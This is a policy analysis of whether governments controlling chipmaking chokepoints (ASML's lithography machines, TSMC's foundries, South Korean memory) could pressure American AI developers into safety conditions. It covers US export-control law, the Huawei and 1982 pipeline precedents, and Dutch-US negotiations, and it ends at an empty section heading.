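# Using control of chipmaking as leverage to impose AI safety conditions

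## Who controls the inputs to AI chips and when that gives leverage

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, and a large data centre uses tens of thousands of them. No country makes these chips alone. American firms design them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. The memory beside each processor comes mainly from South Korea. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), an article from Clingendael, the Dutch institute for international relations, describes this supply chain as advanced and fragile, because a handful of firms dominate each of its most demanding steps.

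Such a step is a chokepoint when so few firms or countries control it that buyers have no adequate substitute. The government with legal authority over the firm is the chokepoint holder. Outside the United States and China, the main holders are the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. In principle, any of them could attach a condition of supply, meaning a commitment that the buyer must accept and keep to continue receiving the goods. An AI safety condition could require, for instance, that outside inspectors test a new model before its release, or that no company train a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. It would have to bind American companies above all, since they train most of the strongest models. These companies clearly need the goods, but they or their government might still refuse the condition.

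### One chip from design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design file. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates this step, helped by CUDA, its software for running general calculations on graphics chips. Clingendael estimated Nvidia's share of the world market at up to 84 percent. Chip designers, including Nvidia's, lay out circuits with electronic design automation software, and three suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned but American-based Siemens EDA) sell roughly three-quarters of it. Google and AMD already design competing AI chips, so a buyer could probably move away from Nvidia within a few years, but replacing the design software would take much longer. The United States controls this step, which gives it counter-leverage, meaning a chokepoint it can use in reply if a foreign government tries to impose conditions on it.

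Lithography machines then print the design onto a silicon wafer by projecting light through, or off, a patterned plate. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where the light falls. The chipmaker washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath and starts again on the next layer. Finer features need shorter wavelengths. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and a film of water between lens and wafer, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. According to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by the policy researcher Dylan, immersion DUV is used for chip generations from 40 nanometres down to 7, and EUV for 5 and below, which includes today's leading AI chips. To make EUV light, a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius.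 Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can make.

ASML, a company in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes every EUV machine in the world, and only Japan's Nikon competes with it in immersion DUV. ASML's own history is the best guide to how long a replacement would take. It began investing in EUV around 1996, by Dylan's account, and its *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, dates the first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing to 2018, over twenty years later. The next version, High NA EUV, took ASML almost ten more years. A newcomer would know that EUV can work, so twenty years is probably too long an estimate, but anything under ten looks optimistic. There is no easy substitute for these machines either. The one analysts cite most often is nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto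 the wafer instead of projecting it, but after years of investment by Canon the stamps still wear out too fast.

Japanese companies dominate two less visible inputs. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm make about nine-tenths of the most advanced photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat and develop wafers alongside an EUV scanner. Japan's hold is much weaker in other process tools, such as those that etch silicon or deposit thin films on it, because Tokyo Electron faces strong American competitors there. A new photoresist supplier needs a working recipe and then a chipmaker willing to test it in a running factory. A fair guess is that this would take a capable chemical company one to several years.

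The wafers go through all this in a foundry, a business that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9 and 5.4 percent. Those shares cover chips of every kind, including cheap ones for cars and household appliances, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to Clingendael. Samsung and Intel own EUV machines and could take over some of the work. But even TSMC, with a proven process and its own engineers, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached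 volume production there only in late 2024. A rival would need longer than that to replace what Taiwan makes.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made roughly four-fifths of it in 2025, and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest. South Korea's control is weaker in one respect than its market share implies, because Micron is American and already knows how to make HBM. But Micron would need several years to build enough factories to replace the South Korean supply. TSMC does most of the packaging, which mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon.

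These replacement times are rough estimates because no buyer has yet had to replace any of these suppliers in full. They rely on how long the incumbents took to establish themselves or now take to expand.

### Who buys ASML's machines

ASML makes almost none of its sales in Europe. Of its €32.7 billion in revenue in 2025, €28.1 billion came from Asia, €4.1 billion from the United States and €0.5 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to its tax report. In 2026 the company said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year, according to DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*.

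China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2025, South Korea for 25, Taiwan for 22 and the United States for 12, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026), which treats these as shares of the number of machines. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026) gives the Chinese and Taiwanese figures as shares of sales, which is how ASML normally reports them. South Korea has since overtaken China. It accounted for 45 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, while China fell to 19 percent from 36 a quarter earlier, according to Techzine's *ASML reports growth despite lower quarterly revenue*. South Korea was still the largest market for new machines in the third quarter, followed by Taiwan and then China, according to 박's *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장* (2026). China buys only older generations of machines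 because export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country since 2019.

This geography complicates any Dutch plan to put pressure on American AI developers. The developers do not buy lithography machines, and the American chipmakers that do take only about an eighth of ASML's output. The developers' chips are made on machines in Taiwan, and the memory on machines in South Korea. A Dutch condition would therefore first affect TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung, whose main business is not training frontier models and whose governments have their own reasons to stay close to Washington. Its effect would also be delayed, because machines already in place would keep printing chips for as long as someone serviced them.

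Withholding EUV machines gives more leverage when they are scarce. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI demand* (2026) reports ASML's warning that its planned supply will not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. The *Financial performance* section of ASML's annual report records 48 EUV machines in its 2025 sales, and in October 2026 the company expected to ship about 65 that year. According to 박, it was considering a 30 percent increase in capacity for 2027 and another 30 percent for 2028, and some customers were already asking about orders for 2030. With demand this high, ASML can quickly sell a machine it refuses one customer to another, so a narrow cutoff costs it little. A cutoff wide enough to squeeze American AI would cost it far more, because it would have to cover Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which together account for nearly all EUV customers.

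### When control of a step becomes leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another government's or firm's decision by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something it needs. Discussions of it usually start with "weaponized interdependence", a term that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in a 2019 article of that name. They argued that economic networks tend to grow hubs through which most of the traffic passes, contrary to the older hope that trade makes countries depend on each other roughly equally. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Their main examples were bank messaging and the internet, where the United States was the state best placed to do both.

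Chips raise the same possibility for smaller states. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) suggests that control of bottlenecks such as advanced semiconductors may give states a structural power that does not come directly from military superiority. Controlling a bottleneck lets a state hurt others, but leverage also requires the target to believe that supplies will stop if it refuses and continue if it agrees, because otherwise it has no reason to give way.

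Dylan, whose essay rests on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, proposes three conditions that a middle power must meet before control of a chokepoint gives it real influence over a leading one. With short names for later use, they are:

- Substitution: the target cannot easily replace the asset.
- Cost: losing the asset costs the target more than the cutoff costs the holder.
- Escalation: the holder can withstand what the target does in return, at least for as long as it matters.

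The substitution test depends on time, because almost anything can be replaced eventually, and a cutoff, or even the fear of one, gives the target a reason to start. China has been under lithography controls for years, and in July 2026 Reuters reported that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion DUV machines. ASML's shares fell about 10 percent in two days, wiping out more than €60 billion in market value, according to Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (2026). Immersion DUV is the older generation of machine, and ASML's position in EUV is far safer. Still, a holder that uses its chokepoint should expect its leverage to weaken afterwards.

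South Korea, Taiwan and the United States together accounted for 59 percent of ASML's €24.5 billion in machine sales in 2025. Stopping sales to all three would cost the company about €14 billion a year, before any loss of service income or damage to its Dutch suppliers. American losses might well be larger in money, since so much investment in data centres assumes a growing supply of chips, but the American economy is more than twenty times the size of the Dutch one and can absorb more. The cost test is a little too simple, because it leaves out how much each side cares about the outcome. A government convinced that unsafe AI threatened its own population could reasonably accept a cutoff that hurt it more than it hurt the target. An American government convinced that it was in a race with China could also accept heavy losses.

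The escalation condition looks like the hardest of the three to satisfy. Dylan distinguishes vertical escalation, inside the same supply chain, from horizontal escalation into other kinds of dependence such as finance or security. ASML is exposed to both. The light source in every EUV machine comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, so the US government could respond to a Dutch cutoff by blocking exports of the light sources. ASML is the purest monopoly in the chain, but the Netherlands only partly controls it, because ASML has 5,100 suppliers and no alternative source for some of its most important parts.

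### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Governments and commentators discuss chip chokepoints with at least three aims in mind, and they often cite evidence for one when arguing about another.

The most familiar use of this control is to deny chips to China. The United States imposed broad export controls in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 with rules meant to stop ASML, Nikon and Canon from exporting their best machines there. The effectiveness of these controls is disputed. Clingendael points to claims that SMIC has already produced 5-nanometre circuits without the latest Western equipment. Denial involves no bargain, because the holder only wants the target to go without. In this case, the holder also has the support of the most powerful country in the chain.

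Securing access to American AI is a different aim. Governments that cannot build frontier models worry that Washington might one day restrict their access, and some hope to make themselves too useful to cut off. Clingendael, for example, advises the European Union to keep supporting ASML and the next generation of chip companies so that Europe has something to bargain with. In this case the bargain would be with the United States, which would give up fairly little by agreeing, because American companies make money by selling access.

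Safety conditions would require much more of American developers, who would have to limit their own conduct, keep doing so after the chips arrived, and let someone check. Their government might see the limits as helping China and resist on the developers' behalf. A chokepoint holder would need more leverage to impose safety conditions than to secure access, and would have to keep that leverage for as long as the commitment was supposed to last.

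None of the four chokepoint holders is publicly known to have tried to impose safety conditions on American developers, so most of the evidence has to come from attempts to deny or secure access, and from older disputes over other goods. The denial of chips to China helps show how a cutoff works in practice and how soon the target finds substitutes, but it provides little evidence about whether an ally can change the US government's mind. Disputes in which a smaller supplier wanted something from the United States are a better guide to that question.

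## How US law reaches chips and tools made abroad

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a lithography machine, but the United States can also restrict these exports because it applies some of its export rules to goods that foreign companies make abroad and sell to foreign customers. These rules are called extraterritorial controls. A chokepoint holder that tried to impose conditions on American AI developers would therefore be bargaining with a government that already regulates some of what the holder's companies sell.

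The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US export rules on chips and chipmaking tools. They cover foreign-made goods in two main ways. The de minimis rule depends on how much American content a product contains, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on whether its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Neither rule stops a sale by itself, because BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the regulations that contains both, treats being "subject to" US rules as separate from needing a licence. Many products are subject to the rules for years without needing one. The US government can later stop a sale by adding a licence requirement and then refusing the licence.

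### Counting the American parts

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to US export controls if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its total value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. For some sensitive goods, any controlled content is enough. These include certain military goods, some encryption technology and, since October 2023, a class of immersion DUV lithography machine, unless the country it ships from has its own export controls on the machine.

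According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, an American part generally counts as "controlled" only if it would need a licence, or a formal exception from one, to go to the product's final destination. The same machine can therefore have a different controlled American share for different customers.

Suppose a European company sells a chipmaking tool for $60 million. It contains $20 million of American parts, but only $6 million of them would need a licence for China, and the rest are ordinary pumps, cables and fittings. For a Chinese buyer the share is 6 divided by 60, or 10 percent. The tool escapes the 25 percent threshold, and the company could add another $9 million of controlled parts before that changed. If BIS moves this type of tool to the zero list, the same sale comes under US rules, and replacing $5.9 million of the $6 million would not help. (A share of exactly 10 percent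 would pass a 10 percent threshold as well, because the rule catches only what exceeds it. For Iran, however, the ordinary parts count too, and the share rises to 33 percent.)

Until March 1987, any amount of American content brought a foreign product under US rules (BIS, 2008). The thresholds that replaced this rule gave foreign manufacturers a predictable way to stay outside US control, but BIS has been removing that option for chipmaking tools. Under BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), a single controlled American chip inside certain advanced tools can bring them under US rules when they are going to China, although BIS exempted shipments from some allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

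### Tracing the American tools

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can cover a processor made in Taiwan even if it contains no American parts. The processor must meet two tests, which *Bureau of Industry and Security Final Rule Focuses on Advanced-Node Integrated Circuit* (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024) describes as the product scope and the destination or end-user scope.

A chip can meet the product test in either of two ways, neither of which requires calculating a percentage of American content. It may be the direct product of specified American technology or software, as when an engineer lays out its circuits with American design software. Or it may come from a plant in which a "major component" is itself the product of American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment counts wherever it is made,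 so an etching machine that an American company builds in Singapore counts as much as one from California.

Almost every advanced chip falls under the rule. The three main suppliers of chip design software all operate under US jurisdiction. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California, sell machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and every leading foundry depends on some of them. For its chips to fall clearly outside the rule, a foundry would have to replace every essential American machine, and its customers would have to replace their design software. Germann, Rolf and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Chip War Made in Germany?* that BIS has in effect banned shipments of leading graphics processors to China from anywhere in the world.

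The second test is where the product is going or who will receive it. BIS has written about a dozen versions of the FDPR, and each combines a list of products with a list of places or customers. Some cover companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that others may not supply without a licence. Others cover whole countries, such as Russia or Iran. In most versions the seller must have "knowledge" of the destination or customer, which under these regulations includes being aware that a particular destination or customer is highly probable. BIS can also tell an individual company that its products are covered. It can do this orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

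For AI chips, the destination test now excludes almost nothing. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes how BIS extended the advanced computing version of the test from listed groups of countries to the whole world. It did so in the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS rescinded most of the scheme in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

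An AI chip going from Taiwan to Germany is therefore already under US rules, even if the exporter needs no licence for Germany. This weakens one advantage a chokepoint holder has in a seller's market, the ability to sell to one customer what it refuses to another. If Taiwan stopped supplying American data centres and offered the chips to European ones, Washington could require a licence for those sales and refuse to grant it.

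### Huawei and TSMC in 2020

The FDPR's first major test in the chip industry involved Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, which cut it off from most American suppliers. TSMC kept making the processors Huawei designed because their American content was below the 25 percent threshold.

On 15 May 2020 BIS closed this gap with a new version of the FDPR, aimed at chips that Huawei designed and foreign foundries made with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders the same day, but a grace period allowed it to finish existing ones. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that it did not plan to ship wafers to Huawei after 14 September, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC cuts off computer chip sales to Huawei under US sanctions*. A licence could have allowed shipments to continue, but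 Frumusanu (2020), in *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*, thought one unlikely. In August BIS widened the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy those off the shelf instead.

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). TSMC's annual report for 2020 does not name its customers, but the second-largest, "Customer B", is almost certainly Huawei. Customer B accounted for 14 percent of revenue in 2019 and 12 percent in 2020. Sales to it rose from NT$153 billion to NT$167 billion, even though shipments to Huawei were due to end in mid-September 2020, probably because Huawei stocked up while it could. TSMC's total revenue grew by 25 percent that year, so losing Huawei did not shrink its business by anything like 14 percent.

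A US rule was enough to make TSMC comply, without an order from Taiwan's government, because the company depended on American machines and software and earned well over half of its revenue from North American customers. Huawei eventually found a partial substitute. Bradford, Li and Waxman note in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that Huawei unveiled a 7-nanometre chip in 2023, when TSMC was already moving to 3 nanometres.

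The case is good evidence that the United States can make a chokepoint firm stop selling to China. It is much weaker evidence of how a dispute between the United States and the firm's own government would go, because Taipei did not resist. The best precedent for such a dispute is almost forty years older.

### The Soviet gas pipeline in 1982

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. West German, French, Italian and British companies had contracts to supply equipment for it, and many of its turbines relied on rotors designed by General Electric. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American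 licences. The extension to licensees rested on the same idea as today's foreign direct product rule (FDPR), that American technology brings a foreign product under American law.

The allies refused to cooperate. The European Community protested in August that the measures violated international law. Margaret Thatcher's government, usually close to Reagan, used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies in Britain to comply, including John Brown, which was building turbines. France went further and requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a Texan company's subsidiary, so that it was legally obliged to deliver its compressors. West Germany and Italy also insisted that their companies honour their contracts. European anger grew that summer when Reagan extended an agreement to sell American grain to the Soviet Union, because it looked as though he wanted Europeans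 to bear most of the cost of his policy.

As the first compressors left France in late August, the United States issued denial orders, which cut off named companies from American goods and technology. It first penalized two French companies, Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, and then British, Italian and West German suppliers. It soon narrowed the penalties to oil and gas equipment.

The dispute reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that pick up ground vibrations in searches for oil and gas. The geophones were bound for the Soviet Union, and Sensor said the American embargo prevented it from delivering them. The buyer sued, and on 17 September 1982 the District Court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The judge found that Dutch law governed the contract and that Sensor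 was a Dutch company, whoever owned it. International law generally lets a state regulate its own nationals, conduct that threatens its security, and conduct abroad that has direct effects on its territory. The judge found that none of these grounds justified applying the American ban to this sale.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He said he did so because the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but France immediately denied being party to any such agreement. The pipeline went ahead and began delivering Soviet gas in 1984.

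The allies won because their governments acted together and did not leave the decision to their companies. They also had a technical advantage that chipmakers lack. Some European manufacturers had already received their American rotors, and a French company, Alsthom, had a licence and the ability to make more. A foundry that loses American software updates, spare parts and engineers has no comparable stockpile. In the Sensor ruling, a Dutch judge refused to let a Dutch company use an American prohibition as a defence, but the ruling did not protect the company from American penalties.

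### Forbidding a sale and compelling one

These rules can forbid ASML and TSMC from selling, but none of them can compel a Dutch or Taiwanese company to sell to an American. A company that has a licence may still decline to ship. The regulations define a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another, so they have little bearing on a machine that ASML refuses to send from Veldhoven to Arizona. If the Dutch government prohibited that export, neither the de minimis rule nor the FDPR could override the prohibition. The Sensor precedent would not help an American buyer either, since a Dutch court would have to take its own country's prohibition into account.

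Governments can compel sales on their own territory, as France did in 1982. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. It could probably reach the output of TSMC's factory in Arizona, but it does not extend to TSMC's factories in Hsinchu or ASML's in Veldhoven.

The export rules let Washington punish a firm that refuses its conditions. The most direct punishments would be to stop supplying the firm or put it on the Entity List. BIS can also issue denial orders that bind both foreign and American companies. A ban on American parts and services would deprive ASML of the EUV light sources from San Diego, and TSMC of replacement parts for its American machines and visits from the engineers who maintain them.

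New US controls could disrupt a company's software sooner than its hardware. Much industrial software stops working unless the supplier renews a digital key, and BIS treats such a key as equivalent to the software or machine it unlocks. A new US licence requirement therefore applies to the next renewal, even if the company bought the original product without restriction. A company that already owns everything it needs could lose the use of some of it within months.

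Washington could also punish the country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, warns that countries that tolerate evasion of BIS's controls on Chinese access to data centres could face penalties including import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system. The same tools would be available against a country that withheld chips from the United States, but using them would need its own justification, because BIS wrote this list for countries that let chips leak to China.

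The United States needs what these companies make. Without light sources, ASML cannot build EUV machines for Intel, and without American software and parts, TSMC would eventually stop making Nvidia's processors. A full cutoff would therefore add to the shortage that the Dutch or Taiwanese government had created. A selective cutoff could be more effective. BIS could license parts only for machines going to approved factories, or software only for chips going to approved customers. BIS would still not be ordering anyone to sell, so the company would keep its legal right to refuse, but if it refused American terms, it would sell very little.

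### What allied companies and governments can do

The simplest defence against US controls is to buy fewer American parts. Germann and colleagues studied three German suppliers to the chip industry and found that all three had tried to protect their Chinese business from the controls. SÜSS MicroTec, which makes chipmaking tools, closed its Californian factory in 2020 and moved production of one type of scanner to Taiwan. It told investors that it was looking for alternatives to its American suppliers because it could lose Chinese customers by using their parts. By then it bought only 6 percent of its supplies in North America. Merck, a German maker of specialty gases and chemicals, planned to rely less on American raw materials and invested in a new site in China, although 64 percent of its long-term assets were in the United States. Siemens kept two Chinese distributors until the US government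 put them on the Entity List in June 2023.

China provided about an eighth of revenue at both Merck and Siemens, so it was not an especially large market for either. Germann and colleagues think the better explanation is the German car industry, which buys from the same network of suppliers and has a lot to lose in China. This seems plausible, though three companies are too few to establish it. The cases do show that firms in allied countries start to reduce their exposure well before a rule forces them to.

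Replacing American parts works best against the de minimis rule, and only while the threshold is above zero. If the $60 million tool in the example contained $16 million of controlled content, the company could get back under 25 percent by replacing a little over $1 million of it. To escape the FDPR, it would have to replace the American technology behind the product, which is far harder. SÜSS MicroTec has no factory left in the United States, but it still uses American technology and a customer's American research facilities, and Germann and colleagues conclude that the FDPR could reach it. For EUV machines and leading foundries, a complete redesign would probably take many years. Smaller suppliers can replace American technology faster, so each new American rule is likely to weaken US control over them first.

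Foreign governments can also forbid their companies to obey US laws. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It prohibits European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars European courts from enforcing judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for their losses. The annex does not include US export controls on chips, though the European Commission could propose adding them.

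Blocking statutes have a poor record. The EU updated its statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement, but large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a major gas project there because it could not risk losing access to American banks. A blocking statute gives a company a second legal duty without removing the first, and BIS states that complying with a foreign law does not excuse a breach of the US rules. In 1982 European governments were prepared to see their companies punished and to keep up the dispute until Washington gave way. Without that willingness, companies mostly have to choose which law to break, and most choose to keep their American business.

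The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government. It applies when a country outside the EU uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The Commission investigates, the member states decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion, and the EU then tries to negotiate. If that fails, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and investment, or export restrictions. An American threat to cut off ASML's light sources unless the Dutch government dropped a safety condition would fit the definition well.

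The instrument would be a slow defence because the steps can take most of a year. The Netherlands would also need the support of governments that might not share its views on AI safety and would face some of the American retaliation. The EU did not use the instrument during its 2025 tariff dispute with Washington. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea cannot use it because they are outside the EU. The instrument covers only pressure on the EU and its members, so a Dutch threat to withhold machines until the United States changed its AI policy would be lawful under it, but the threat would look a lot like what the EU defines as coercion when others do it.

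## The Netherlands and ASML under American pressure

Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its more advanced lithography machines to China. The Netherlands has conceded most of what Washington asked for, usually late, and in 2026 it began campaigning openly against an American bill that would take away much of its control over these sales. If controlling a chokepoint as strong as ASML were enough to change American policy, the effect should be visible here.

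### One EUV machine, then the immersion machines

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. The Trump administration looked for a way to block the sale under US law. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had found the machine's American content to be below the 25 percent de minimis threshold, so they had to persuade the Dutch instead. They raised the sale in several rounds of talks, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology. The licence expired that summer, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

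Chinese chipmakers went on buying immersion DUV machines. These machines cannot print the finest features of a 7-nanometre chip in a single exposure, but a chipmaker can expose the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. The patterns must line up almost perfectly, so the later rules sort machines by overlay, a measure of the error in placing one pattern on top of another.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and began asking its allies to do the same. President Biden raised immersion DUV lithography with Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reached an understanding with the Dutch that neither government published. The Dutch issued their rule in June, and it took effect in September. According to Dylan, it required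 a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

Two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, remained outside the Dutch rule. In October 2023, weeks after Huawei unveiled its 7-nanometre chip, the United States brought them under its own rules. It set the de minimis threshold at zero for machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres bound for factories that made advanced chips. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the restriction Washington wanted, introducing its own licence requirement for the same machines. The American rule exempted countries with equivalent controls, so ASML could again apply to The Hague for these licences.

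In December 2024 the United States added two versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for the Netherlands and Japan but not for South Korea or Taiwan. The exemptions depend on where a shipment starts, so an ASML machine re-exported from a third country can still need an American licence.

ASML's Chinese business grew while these rules were coming in. China accounted for 14 percent of its machine sales in 2022, 29 percent in 2023, 41 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. China's share of immersion machine sales rose more steeply, from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. Chinese companies were probably buying ahead of restrictions they expected. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Part of that fall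 is due to the fast growth of ASML's sales to everyone else.

### What the negotiators remembered

Dylan used these negotiations to test whether ASML gave the Dutch government any leverage over the United States. The study took a few weeks and relied on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the talks. Dylan coded their answers, including which sources of Dutch leverage they named and whether they thought the Netherlands would have acted on the same timetable without American pressure. The interviews suggested that it would not have. One former US official said that the Dutch acted because the United States was forcing them to. The Dutch had good reason to hold back, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, most of it in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

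The Dutch arguably bargained well. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers before any ally had agreed to follow, at considerable cost to Lam Research in particular. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, called this a "down payment" to show allies that the United States was making sacrifices too. The controls also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese companies manage without EUV.

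The Dutch government then took five months to turn the January understanding into a rule. In September 2023 it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the newly controlled machines until January 2024, and ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and another 16 in November. Even the American zero percent rule helped Dutch ministers, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them.

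The interviewees also credited Rutte and his national security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, who took a personal interest, and a small group of Dutch officials who could argue technical details with the Americans. These officials worked closely with ASML, and the two sometimes joined calls together.

Most of these apparent successes have another explanation. The United States is unlikely to have imposed the October 2022 controls without expecting them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the whole timetable in January 2023, so the five months were planned. The autumn shipments do look like a brief Dutch gain, but the Dutch government had not expected ASML to sell so much. Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him the same month. In January 2024 the Dutch government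 revoked the licences for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

Several former US officials told Dylan that they should have moved faster. They could have used the FDPR, which one of them called a "pistol on the table", from the start. They said they had held back mainly because they valued the alliance. The Biden administration had promised to rebuild relations with allies and preferred to work with them. Some also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. No former US official named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

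This is the study's most important finding, but it has limits. Former American officials have little reason to say that a small ally worried them. They also had no explicit threat to weigh, since the Dutch government is not publicly known to have threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers. The interviews are good evidence that Dutch control of ASML did not by itself deter Washington, but they cannot show what Washington would have done if the Dutch had credibly threatened to stop supplies.

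### American parts and Dutch consent

Some of the former officials found such a threat hard to imagine. One said that using ASML as a weapon would require a tolerance for risk that the Dutch had never shown. A large part of the reason is that ASML depends on American technology.

ASML owes its position in EUV partly to a decision by the US Congress. In 1996 Congress cut funding for the Energy Department's research on EUV, and Intel organised a consortium to continue it. Nikon and Canon stayed outside because of trade tensions with Japan, while ASML was allowed in and received a licence to manufacture the machines. In 2001 ASML completed the purchase of Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also held a licence. ASML was then the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

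The licence probably matters less now, because patents usually last 20 years and most of the original ones must have expired. The EUV light sources from San Diego are a more immediate problem. Each has more than 450,000 components, and only Cymer, working with the German laser company Trumpf, can build one. Another ASML subsidiary, HMI in San Jose, makes the electron-beam tools that find defects too small for ordinary inspection. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is the old Silicon Valley Group campus in Wilton, Connecticut. The US government can stop exports from these sites as easily as from Cymer.

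ASML is slightly less exposed to American pressure on immersion DUV. Cymer also makes the light sources for these machines, but the Japanese company Gigaphoton makes competing ones. Changing suppliers would still take time, and Japan might not want to help ASML avoid an American rule.

Washington's need for Dutch consent arguably gives Europe leverage too. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States could not simply impose its changes, "because the Americans need us too". Dutch customs officers can inspect a machine before export, and Dutch licensing officials can ask ASML for records that an American agency might struggle to get. ASML also has strong reason to obey a Dutch export rule, whereas an American rule that depends on a few American components gives it a reason to replace them. The US administration spent two years negotiating even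 though it had the FDPR available, so it must have thought Dutch cooperation was worth having.

But the same negotiations suggest that Dutch consent was more convenient than necessary. When the Dutch rule left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the United States restricted them within months and let the Netherlands catch up. Dutch consent mainly saved Washington trouble and ill feeling, so its value depended on how much US leaders minded those things. In 2026, members of Congress proposed relying on it much less.

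### What the MATCH Act would require

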